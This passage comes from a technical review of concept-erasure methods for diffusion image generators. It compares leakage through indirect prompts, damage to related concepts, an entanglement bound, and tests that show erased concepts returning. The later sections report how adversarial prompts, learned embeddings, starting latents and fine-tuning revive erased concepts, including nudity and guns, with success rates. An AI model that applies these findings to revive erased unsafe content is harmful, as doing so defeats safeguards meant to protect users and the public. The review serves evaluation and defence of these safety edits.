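where D is the largest difference that any classifier in a chosen family can find between the two groups' vectors. For each classifier, this difference is the share of target vectors it flags minus the share of safe vectors it flags. The denoiser is frozen, so the chance of drawing a horse depends only on the vectors it receives, and groups with nearly the same vectors must give nearly the same results. If safe prompts produce a horse 1% of the time and the best classifier flags 60% of target vectors and 55% of safe ones, target prompts can produce a horse at most 6% of the time.

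The guarantee holds only if the family of classifiers can detect whatever makes the denoiser draw a horse. In practice, the discriminator is one trained network and might miss a difference that the denoiser can use.

Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on direct and adversarial prompts. They report that it resisted attacks better than the comparison methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had the lowest attack success rate on version 3.5, a diffusion transformer that also uses T5. The version 3.5 result extends the evidence beyond the older U-Net models, but neither experiment tested indirect prompts. The bound applies to prompts like those in the target group, and the training prompts in that group contain the concept explicitly. Someone could add "a jockey on the last bend of the racetrack" to the group, but its safe partner would need a different rider or a different mount, and the encoder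 would learn to confuse the two.

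## What erasure does to related concepts

Training an edit on more wordings, pictures or adversarial inputs lets it block more of the ways to evoke a concept. It also makes the edit more likely to affect neighbour concepts, which are different things that resemble the target. For example, a model that has stopped drawing manes and long legs when asked for a horse may draw them badly when asked for a donkey.

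### Look-alikes and pairs

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts related in four ways: objects that look alike (cats and tigers), artists with similar styles, members of the same category (goldfish and koi), and things often named together (sun and moon). The researchers used five methods to erase 43 targets from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. They then used CLIP to classify images generated from prompts that named the target, a synonym or a related concept. One of the methods, Receler, adds small layers after each cross-attention layer and trains them against adversarial prompts.

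In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the tests on objects that look alike.

| Recognised (%) | Target | Synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Usual partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
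| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

UCE did the least harm to related concepts, but it also left the target recognisable in 41.8% of the pictures meant to show it. Receler removed synonyms best, but it also lost most of the goldfish's relatives. Stronger erasure doesn't always do more harm, though. Receler preserved similar objects about as well as ESD did, while removing far more of the target and its synonyms. Erasure also damaged pairs such as lock and key, even though the two look nothing alike, probably because captions and pictures so often include both.

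Some of this damage may be avoidable, because Amara and colleagues used the empty prompt as the anchor for every method that needed one. Bui and colleagues had found that this anchor is especially harmful to concepts closely related to the erased one.

Recognition rates can also miss a loss of picture quality. In the first version of *EraseBench* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025), 11 people each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that had not been erased. One picture in each pair came from the unedited model and the other from a model edited with UCE. The judges preferred the unedited model's picture for overall quality 74.2% of the time and the edited model's 10.4% of the time. UCE had the smallest loss of recognition among the five methods, so its pictures of related concepts were usually recognisable but visibly worse.

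*EMMA*, the benchmark with descriptive prompts, also compares how erasure affects random concepts and the five that ChatGPT selected as most similar to the target. About 94% of the unedited model's pictures were recognisable for both groups of objects. After MACE, the figures were 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones. They were 87.8% and 74.6% after ESD, and 93.4% and 86.0% after UCE. When the researchers erased "apple" and asked for an orange, several edited models produced orange-coloured pictures without the features of the fruit.

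Erasure did more damage to artists' styles, including styles not closely related to the erased one. After UCE removed one artist, recognition of randomly chosen artists fell from 67.5% to 39.7%, and recognition of similar artists fell from 68.7% to 30.2%. MACE did much less damage, leaving recognition at 62.4% and 58.1%, respectively. The celebrity results are harder to interpret because recognition of random celebrities rose from 78.7% to 89.9% after MACE, and erasing one actor is unlikely to improve portraits of others. The methods ran on different image-generation code, which might explain the rise.

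### Changes in how the model draws people

An edit can also affect pictures unrelated to the target. *EMMA* tests this with sets of prompts such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a man" or "a woman" in place of "a person". The gender score is the neutral picture's similarity to the man's picture minus its similarity to the woman's. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the score is 0.01, a slight lean towards men. The ethnicity scores work the same way, with White people as the reference group.

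The gender score, measured by CLIP similarity, was 0.005 for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and between 0.007 and 0.014 after ESD, depending on the kind of concept erased. UCE and MACE raised it in some domains and lowered it in others. The paper's discussion says ESD consistently amplified ethnic bias too, but its tables don't support this. The score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for Asian people stayed level or fell.

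Even the gender result depends on how similarity is measured. With a measure that compares the structure of two pictures instead of their meaning, ESD hardly changed the score (0.051 before, 0.046 to 0.052 after). The differences are small and reported without margins of error. Single cases can show a larger change. For example, after ESD erased "cat", pictures of two people riding an elephant looked noticeably more like the pictures of two men. The researchers suspect that longer fine-tuning shifts bias more, but they compared only five methods, which differ in many other ways.

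### Thirteen methods and four kinds of prompt

Yian Wang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois compared leakage with neighbour damage on a larger scale in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026). They applied thirteen erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as the main targets. They gave each edited model direct prompts and indirect ones made from words that often appear with the target's name in web captions, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" for a horse. Neighbour prompts named related concepts, such as a donkey or a zebra, and control prompts named unrelated things, such as a cactus or a jellyfish.

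CLIP assigned each picture to one of 65 labels. In the table, "kept" means the recognition rate after erasure as a percentage of the rate before. SEOT and SAFREE both adjust the prompt's embedding during generation, and EraseDiff fine-tunes the model while balancing erasure against retention. Safe Latent Diffusion ran at its strongest setting.

| Method | Target removed, direct prompts (%) | Target drawn, indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Controls kept (%) |
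|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (four animals) | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
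| SalUn | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(STEREO's 98.5 is the average of its results for the five targets. The paper's summary table prints 99.8.)

The other two methods, CPE and TRUST, aim to protect neighbours. CPE removed the target from 99.6% of direct-prompt images and kept 71.9% of neighbours, while TRUST removed it from 94.2% and kept 76.4%. None of the thirteen methods averaged both more than 90% removal on direct prompts and more than 80% of neighbours kept.

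STEREO, which collects many ways to revive the erased concept and then erases them together, nearly stopped the leakage but lost most of the related concepts. SEOT kept 85.1% of the related concepts, but the erased concept still appeared in 24.5% of its images from indirect prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion and RECE both beat STEREO on all four measures and kept about three times as many related concepts, so most of STEREO's damage comes from its method and isn't necessary to stop leaks.

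The averages hide large differences between targets. The unedited model drew a cat for 96.0% of the indirect cat prompts but a castle for only 9.5% of the indirect castle prompts, so low leakage for castles is weak evidence that erasure worked. AdvUnlearn cut the rate from 75.5% to 23.0% for horses but only from 27.0% to 20.0% for dogs. UCE's scores vary so much that nearly all of its leakage must have come from a single target.

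A bigger problem is that some of the neighbours are examples of the erased concept. The researchers chose neighbours whose activations were close to the target's. For "dog", this produced puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. For "horse", it produced mare, stallion, foal and pony as well as donkey, mule and zebra. Someone who erases "dog" probably wants labradors to disappear too. EraseBench treats Siamese cats as part of the concept "cat", and Saha and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model could still generate cars after "vehicle" was erased. By that standard, STEREO's score of 1.8% for neighbours of "dog" indicates thorough erasure. Results for separate concepts, such as zebras or tigers, are better evidence of unwanted damage, but the averages combine them with results for examples of the erased concept.

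### Measuring the overlap

To explain why some targets are harder to isolate, Wang and colleagues define an entanglement coefficient, κ (kappa). For each prompt, they record the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through denoising, and average it over the image. This gives one vector. A concept's region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose pictures show the concept, thickened by a small radius so that it has a volume. Then

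κ = volume of the target's region that other concepts share / volume of the target's region

κ measures how much of the target's region is shared with other concepts, from none of it at 0 to all of it at 1.

These volumes can't be calculated directly, so the researchers estimate κ from samples. The estimate is the share of the target's vectors that have a neighbour's vector no further away than the median distance between two of the target's own vectors. If eight out of ten horse vectors have a pony or donkey vector that close, the estimate is 0.8. The results were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

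Those high values are partly due to the choice of neighbours. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse samples, while donkeys cover 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. Without the neighbours that are themselves horses, κ for "horse" could be as low as 0.41.

The value for castle is also unstable. It was 0.77 instead of 0.27 when the researchers measured it at step 10 of 50, and it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. The paper contradicts itself about the neighbours. It says that the estimate stays at 0.27 even with only one neighbour on the list, but also that no single neighbour covers more than 12% of the castle samples. The researchers rely on the ranking of the targets, which changed much less than the values.

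### A lower limit on the damage

The paper's central result is a theorem:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Apart from κ, it has three symbols:

- ε (epsilon) is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model draws the target.
- γ (gamma) is the average distance that the edit may move the activations for prompts about other concepts.
- L limits how sharply the picture can depend on the activations. If two activations are a distance d apart, the probabilities of drawing a given concept differ by at most L × d.

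The theorem assumes that such an L exists, and that the same L holds when one activation comes from the original model and the other from the edited one. It also assumes that an edit that erases the target this thoroughly moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. The proof then has three steps:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target. Afterwards it does so with probability at most ε. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L, which gives a minimum for Δ.
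2. Other concepts share a fraction κ of that region. At least a fraction κ of the prompts about other concepts therefore land there, and the edit moves each of them by at least Δ.
3. The average movement for other concepts is therefore at least κΔ, which is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

If κ is above zero, an edit can't make both ε and γ zero. Suppose L is 0.0034 and the edited model leaks 3.5% of the time, as STEREO did on average. The minimum movement is then 0.27 × 0.965/0.0034, or about 77, for castle and 0.89 × 0.965/0.0034, or about 253, for dog. STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by 75.9 for castle and 257.0 for dog, which looks like a close match.

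### Testing the argument

The match isn't independent evidence, because the researchers calculated L by putting STEREO's measured movements into the bound and solving for it. This gave values between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets, and they argue that this consistency supports the theorem. But they measured the movements at one layer and κ at another, while the theorem needs both at the same layer. With the κ values they report for the layer where they measured the movements, L ranges from about 0.0015 for cat to 0.0050 for castle, so it is no longer consistent across targets.

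Step 2 has a more basic weakness. κ is a share of the target's region, but the proof needs a share of the prompts about other concepts. Suppose the target's region has a volume of 10 and other concepts share 8 of it, so κ is 0.8. Suppose also that there are 100 other concepts, whose regions are the same size and don't overlap one another. If prompts spread evenly over those regions, the share that lands in the overlap is 8/1,000, or 0.8% instead of 80%. The paper's appendix closes this gap by assuming that the share is at least κ. It says this holds when activations spread roughly evenly through each region, but the example shows that an even spread isn't enough.

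The paper's measurements for "horse" show the effect. In a separate experiment on the unedited model, changing the wording of prompts gave an L of about 0.174, in units that average the activations. With STEREO, horses still appeared 7.5% of the time, so the minimum average movement would be 0.81 × 0.925/0.174, or about 4.3. STEREO moved neighbouring concepts by about 9.0 and unrelated ones by 2.1. If one in ten of the other concepts is a neighbour, the average is 0.1 × 9.0 + 0.9 × 2.1, or about 2.8, which is below the supposed minimum. A larger true value of L would lower that minimum, but also weaken the bound.

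The assumption about L is also doubtful for edited models. The researchers checked it only within the original model, while the proof compares the original with the edited one. An edit to a later layer could remove the horse without changing the activations at the measured layer. SEOT may be an example, since it removed most targets from direct prompts but had no measurable effect at the layer used for the movements. Step 1 also assumes that a prompt that produced a horse once will always produce one.

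Finally, γ measures movement, and movement isn't the same as damage:

| Target | κ | STEREO: movement of neighbours | STEREO: neighbours kept (%) | ESD: movement of neighbours | ESD: neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 32.0 | 128.4 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.6 | 194.8 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.7 | 213.6 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.8 | 221.0 | 58.0 |
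| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.8 | 235.4 | 93.5 |

For dog, the two methods moved the neighbours' activations by similar distances, yet ESD kept 93.5% of the neighbours and STEREO kept 1.8%. For castle, ESD moved the activations further than STEREO did but still kept far more neighbours. The direction of the movement evidently matters more than its length, so a method that moves activations in a harmless direction could preserve neighbours well however large κ is.

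So the theorem doesn't establish how much damage an erasure must cause, but its underlying idea is still reasonable. If a donkey prompt and a horse prompt produce nearly the same activations, an edit that acts on those activations will tend to affect both prompts similarly.

The measurements give this idea some support. The share of neighbours kept falls steadily as κ rises with STEREO, and in the same order with AdvUnlearn, from 83.1% for castle to 63.1% for dog. Wang and colleagues also tested four methods on five more targets. The average share kept fell from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83), a small change in the predicted direction. In the results they report for individual targets, only SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle and ESD on snake passed both the 90% and the 80% marks. Castle and snake are the two targets with the lowest κ.

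Newer models have the problem too. In SDXL, ESD kept 90.9% of neighbours for cat, 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog, again in the order of κ. In FLUX, it kept only 36% to 41% for the same three targets, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. The researchers couldn't measure κ usefully in FLUX, because their substitute measure showed almost complete overlap even between aeroplanes and teapots. They found no overlap for any of the five main targets in the vectors from FLUX's T5 text encoder. Separation in the text vectors evidently didn't protect the neighbours, so the damage must arise later, in the denoiser.

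All ten targets were objects, animals or plants. The study didn't test artists' styles, people or harmful content, where the target may be even harder to separate from related concepts.

### Methods that protect neighbours

CPE adds small trained gates to the attention layers and uses a loss term to preserve other concepts. TRUST fine-tunes only the attention heads most strongly associated with the target, with a penalty on harmful changes. In the thirteen-method comparison, CPE removed the target almost completely on direct prompts and kept 71.9% of neighbours, far more than RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion kept at the same level of erasure. AdvUnlearn did almost as well as CPE, although its retention prompts cover ordinary objects rather than neighbours in particular. TRUST kept 76.4% of neighbours but erased the target less completely.

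Shi and colleagues went further in March 2026 with neighbour-aware erasure, which works without training. It searches Wikipedia titles for concrete, well-known concepts close to the target and then changes the key and value matrices with

P = I − bT + gNT

The first term, I, leaves an embedding unchanged. T picks out the part of the embedding that lies along the target's directions, N does the same for the neighbours' directions, and b and g are strengths between 0 and 1. The second term removes the target, and the third restores what the removed part shared with the neighbours.

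Suppose "horse" and "donkey" are single directions with an overlap of 0.8. With b = 1 and g = 0, removing "horse" also removes 64% (0.8²) of "donkey", measured along the "donkey" direction. With g = 1, the third term restores all of "donkey", and "horse" becomes 0.8 times "donkey", so the model can draw an animal in place of the horse.

Two further stages act during generation. At each denoising step, the method runs the denoiser once to find the parts of the image that still attend to words related to the target. It then runs the denoiser again with that attention reduced and sets internal features to zero wherever the signal remains strong.

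The table compares the results with those of other methods for erasing single dog breeds and for erasing ten breeds at once. Each cell gives recognition of the erased breeds, followed by recognition of the rest.

| Method | Chesapeake Bay retriever (%) | Bluetick (%) | Ten breeds at once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0 / 42.6 | 0 / 45.6 | 0.4 / 1.5 |
| UCE | 4 / 49.1 | 0 / 56.7 | 3.6 / 10.2 |
| RECE | 0 / 61.5 | 0 / 73.3 | 2.0 / 19.5 |
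| Neighbour-aware erasure | 16 / 79.1 | 0 / 75.9 | 26.8 / 91.9 |

For the bluetick, neighbour-aware erasure was only slightly better than RECE. Its advantage was much larger when ten breeds were erased and the other three methods ruined the remaining dogs, but it left more than a quarter of the erased dogs recognisable. Results were similar for ten kinds of flower, with 24.4% of the erased flowers still recognisable and 91.8% of the others preserved. When only the alpine sea holly was erased, the method removed it completely and preserved 82.1% of the other flowers. A method can therefore meet both of the thresholds that Wang and colleagues used, at least when prompts name the flower.

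Indirect prompts would be a harder test. When the list of erased concepts is long, the method applies only the edits whose targets it detects in the prompt, either by their words or by similar embeddings. That probably explains why the other breeds did better when ten concepts were erased than when one was, since most prompts for them triggered no edit. A prompt about a jockey on a racetrack might not trigger an edit either, and the model would still draw the horse.

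## Whether the concept is removed or only avoided

If a model still draws a horse under a jockey after "horse" is erased, it has kept the ability to draw one. If no horse appears, the model may or may not have lost that ability. A coherent picture without a horse is little evidence either way, because a diffusion model produces coherent pictures even from meaningless strings of letters.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of an edit, avoidance and removal. Avoidance changes how the prompt guides the image, but the model can still generate the concept. Removal makes images of the concept unlikely even without a prompt, while the prompt guides the image as it did before. ESD's derivation describes removal, but a model can satisfy ESD's training loss through avoidance.

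### Abrupt switch or gradual decay

Avoidance and removal should produce different images as the edit gets stronger. If the model only avoids the concept, the prompt "dog" soon stops producing dogs, and the images switch abruptly to a varied mix like those the model makes without a prompt. If the concept is removed, the prompt still steers the model towards a dog, but the images gradually get worse until they settle on something similar that the model can still draw.

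Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at each strength and measured how far the pictures' average CLIP vector had moved from the original model's. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the average moved away quickly and then changed little. With gradient ascent, which raises the model's training loss on the target, it moved steadily, and the pictures ended on a consistent replacement. The result was similar with task vectors, a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

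These patterns may partly reflect the training objectives. ESD's frozen teacher sets a fixed target, so the pictures should stop changing once training reaches it, whether or not the model can still draw a dog. Gradient ascent has no fixed target at which to stop. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements. For example, an edit that redirects "dog" to "cat" would produce cats every time.

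### Bringing the concept back

A more direct test is to see whether the concept returns when something other than its name prompts it. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three painters' styles, using more than 100,000 images. Besides examining the replacement pictures, they used three kinds of test:

- Visual context: the erased model fills in a missing part of a picture of the concept, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
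- Altered sampling: the sampling program adds extra noise at each step, so that the picture can develop in more ways.
- Classifier guidance: a small classifier that recognises the concept in half-formed pictures steers the denoising towards it.

An earlier version of the paper also tested adversarial prompts and learned embeddings, which are text vectors fitted to pictures of the concept. The table gives that version's results as the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target concept. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts.

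| Method | Name | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Picture begun by original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
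| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods seem to work when the prompt names the target, but their results differ on the other tests. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u mostly avoid the concept rather than remove it. The fourth test most resembles the example of the jockey on the racetrack, because the model can infer from a partly formed image what belongs in it. When the original model did the first tenth of the denoising, the model edited with UCE completed the target in 42.7% of cases, compared with 78.0% for the unedited model. When the original model did the first fifth, the UCE figure rose to 62.1%.

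Passing one test didn't predict passing another. RECE resisted adversarial prompts better than task vectors did, but learned embeddings revived the concept in 58.2% of its images. STEREO did well on every test in the table, but when its edited model finished pictures started by the original model, the concept's rate of appearance rose from 3.2% to 21.2% as the original model generated more of each picture. Task vectors resisted learned embeddings, but the model edited with them could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

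Some of the tests are weaker than they look. In the filling-in test, the classifier saw the whole picture, including the parts that already showed the target, so even gradient ascent scored 61.7%. In the extra-noise test, Lu and colleagues ran the model at seven noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the target. UCE's model drew the target 4.4% of the time from its name alone, so at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed 27% of the time. That is more than the 21.9% they measured, so repeated attempts alone could explain UCE's result. The same calculation gives only 7% for ESD-u, which scored 27.7%, so the extra noise probably did reveal that ESD-u's model still knew the target.

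Classifier guidance brought back traces of the concept even in models where other tests had not. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so some of these traces may come from the classifier rather than the model.

The methods that came closest to removing the concept also did the most damage to unrelated ones. After STEREO or gradient ascent, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only about 52% of the time. A model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept less often, so its absence is weaker evidence of removal. Lu and colleagues describe removal as only "potentially" complete and conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

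### Negative prompts on erased models

If an edit has broken the link between a word and a concept, the word should also stop working in a negative prompt. In the one-entry example used for ESD, the unedited model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "dog". Negative guidance subtracts the difference of 0.3, which steers the picture away from dogs. If an edit makes "dog" equivalent to the empty prompt, the difference is zero and subtracting it does nothing. ESD instead moves the prediction for "dog" past that point, to −0.1. The difference is then −0.3, and subtracting it would steer the picture towards dogs.

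Shin, Na and colleagues tested such combinations in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (November 2025). They erased nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at four strengths with DUO, which trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They then added Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, both of which need a written list of unwanted things. The table gives the percentage of images that a detector classified as safe, using 95 adversarial prompts for nudity and 150 prompts from I2P for violence.

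| Strength of erasure | Nudity: erasure only | Nudity: with word list | Nudity: with learned embedding | Violence: erasure only | Violence: with word list | Violence: with learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89.7 | 94.7 | 100 | 60.7 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Second | 92.6 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
| Third | 71.6 | 71.6 | 98.9 | 61.3 | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Weakest | 44.2 | 48.4 | 93.7 | 18.7 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

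(The columns with a word list or learned embedding are for Safe Latent Diffusion.)

For nudity, the word list raised the safe share by at most five points. SAFREE's list lowered it in two of the four cases, from 92.6% to 84.2% and from 71.6% to 68.4%. For violence, the word list helped a lot after the weakest erasure and hardly at all after the two strongest. This pattern would be expected if stronger erasure gradually disconnects the words from what they name.

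Shin and colleagues call the improvement for violence marginal because stronger erasure achieves much the same result without a word list. They also measured how closely the pictures resembled the original model's, on a scale where 1 means no visible difference. The weakest erasure with the word list gave 58.0% safe images and a similarity of 0.83, while the next strength up without the list gave 61.3% and 0.82.

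They fix this by replacing the word list with an embedding fitted to pictures of the unwanted content, using the erased model itself. This raised the safe share for nudity to at least 93.7% at every strength. With SAFREE, it also raised the safe share for violence to between 74.0% and 94.7%. Fitting the embedding takes about 15 minutes per model and requires a collection of harmful pictures.

The embedding also changes the pictures more than the word list does, which accounts for part of the improvement. For nudity, the weakest erasure with the embedding gave 93.7% safe images at a similarity of 0.71, while the second-strongest erasure with no added guidance gave 92.6% at 0.70. The embedding therefore had a small advantage over stronger erasure for nudity, and a larger one for violence.

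The results still support the view that erasure breaks the link between the word and the concept but leaves the concept in the model. An embedding fitted to one erased model also worked on the models erased at other strengths, where at least 90% of images were safe, and it produced the unwanted content in the unedited model. Shin and colleagues tested only one erasure method, and the finding may not hold for methods that come closer to removing the concept.

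### Inputs other than text

People who personalise a model or edit photographs often give it inputs besides text. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods in *M-ErasureBench*, using learned embeddings and starting latents recovered from a reference picture. The targets for erasure were ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, dogs and horses. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target. "Access" means whoever prepared the input could use the erased model's weights; otherwise they used the unedited model. The starting latents were used with an empty prompt.

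| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the target | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, no access | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, with access | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Starting latent, no access | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Starting latent, with access | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Training Receler against adversarial prompts protected it from such prompts and from embeddings made without access to the model, but not from attacks that use starting latents. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the connection between text and image without fully erasing the concept.

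The learned embeddings are better evidence for that than the last row is. To recover a starting latent, a program runs the denoising backwards from the reference picture. Running it forwards again in the same model, with the same empty prompt, roughly retraces the path, so the model should return something close to the reference picture, whatever that picture shows. That would explain why three very different methods all score between 92% and 95%. The starting latent for a picture 512 pixels square also has 16,384 numbers, enough to carry much of the picture's content, while the embedding of one token has 768.

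When the latent comes from the unedited model, the result depends more on what the edit changed. UCE changes only the matrices that process the text, so its predictions for an empty prompt are probably close to the original model's, and 95.2% of the targets returned. ESD changed those predictions more, and 57.3% of the targets returned.

Rusanovsky and colleagues found in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) that many different starting latents could lead an erased model to the same picture of the erased concept. They also found that these latents were about as likely to occur as those for unrelated pictures, and suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable. But a model that had never learned the concept might also reproduce such pictures from a suitable latent, so the result doesn't show how much of the concept the erased model retains. Xiang and colleagues' text-free probe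 of Van Gogh's style is less open to this objection, because it failed to recover the style from their own edited model.

Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy, IRECE, that needs no retraining. Partway through denoising, it finds the parts of the picture that attend to the target's name and replaces them with fresh noise. In the hardest test, which used a starting latent and access to the weights, the rate at which the target appeared fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Airplanes and ships mostly disappeared from the pictures, while something else usually replaced dogs and horses. Because IRECE searches the picture, not the prompt, for the target, it might also detect the horse under a jockey, but Weng and colleagues didn't test prompts that describe the target without naming it.

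### Training the model on something else

An erased concept can also return when nobody is trying to revive it. People often fine-tune a released model on a few photographs of their own pet or product. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues measured how this affects an earlier erasure. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned the model on four pictures of one dog, using each of three common tools, and tested it again.

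The table gives the percentage of non-adversarial prompts that produced the erased concept. The second figure in each cell is the highest of the three results after fine-tuning. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases the concept. SHACE is the method Li and colleagues propose.

| Method | Van Gogh's style: before / after (%) | Gun: before / after (%) | Nudity: before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
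| ESD | 2 / 10 | 2 / 24 | 44 / 57 |
| UCE | 2 / 6 | 8 / 14 | 28 / 58 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 / 10 | 0 / 14 | 2 / 30 |
| ResAlign | 8 / 10 | 4 / 8 | 12 / 14 |
| SHACE | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 2 / 6 |

The erasure of Van Gogh's style mostly survived fine-tuning. All the rates for his style are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 prompts, so ESD's increase may amount to four pictures. Nudity returned much more often, sometimes even when a method had done well before fine-tuning. Co-Erasing, which trains on pictures as well as text, had a nudity rate of 2% before fine-tuning and 30% after. Against one kind of adversarial prompt, its rate rose from 12% to 77%.

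Li and colleagues think the cause is attention heads whose output hardly changes during ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, these heads were closer to the original model than other heads. SHACE therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and makes the edit elsewhere.

Their own comparison only partly supports this explanation. With no heads protected, fine-tuning brought guns back in 34% of images from ordinary prompts. Protecting the 30 most stable heads reduced this to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones reduced it to 4%. The choice of heads mattered more against adversarial prompts. These succeeded 16% of the time with the most stable heads protected and about 40% with the others, but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning.

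*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that erased objects return more easily than erased styles. After ESD-u, fine-tuning on only 50 pictures brought golf balls back, and ESD-x was about four times as robust. In Lu and colleagues' test with learned embeddings, however, ESD-u held up much better than ESD-x. The paper suggests that ESD-u is weaker against fine-tuning because ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights and can easily undo its edit. It also suggests that objects are stored in fewer places than styles, but this is hard to reconcile with Zarei and colleagues' finding that a few transformer blocks control most artists' styles.

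Deliberate retraining is much more effective at restoring an erased concept. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, researchers briefly retrained six erased models on pictures in Van Gogh's style. The share of images without his style fell from 99% to 0% for CeFlune, and to between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SPM. It fell much less for AdvUnlearn, from 92% to 72.5%, probably because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which this retraining did not change. The paper points out that easy restoration could be useful if a publisher no longer needs to erase a concept.

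*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) concludes from similar experiments that UCE and ESD suppress concepts without removing them. Quick relearning alone is weak evidence for this, since short fine-tuning can also teach models new styles and objects. A fair comparison would need a model never trained on Van Gogh's paintings. The return of guns after training on pictures of a dog is stronger evidence, because none of those pictures showed a gun.

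### The claim of permanence

A suitable input or some retraining can revive a concept that ESD has erased. The erasure is therefore not permanent, and the edited weights are not safe to distribute in all cases, although Gandikota and colleagues claimed both permanence and safety in 2023. Later in the same paper, they wrote only that users could not "easily" circumvent the erasure. This is more accurate, since direct prompts for Van Gogh's style still mostly failed after ordinary fine-tuning.

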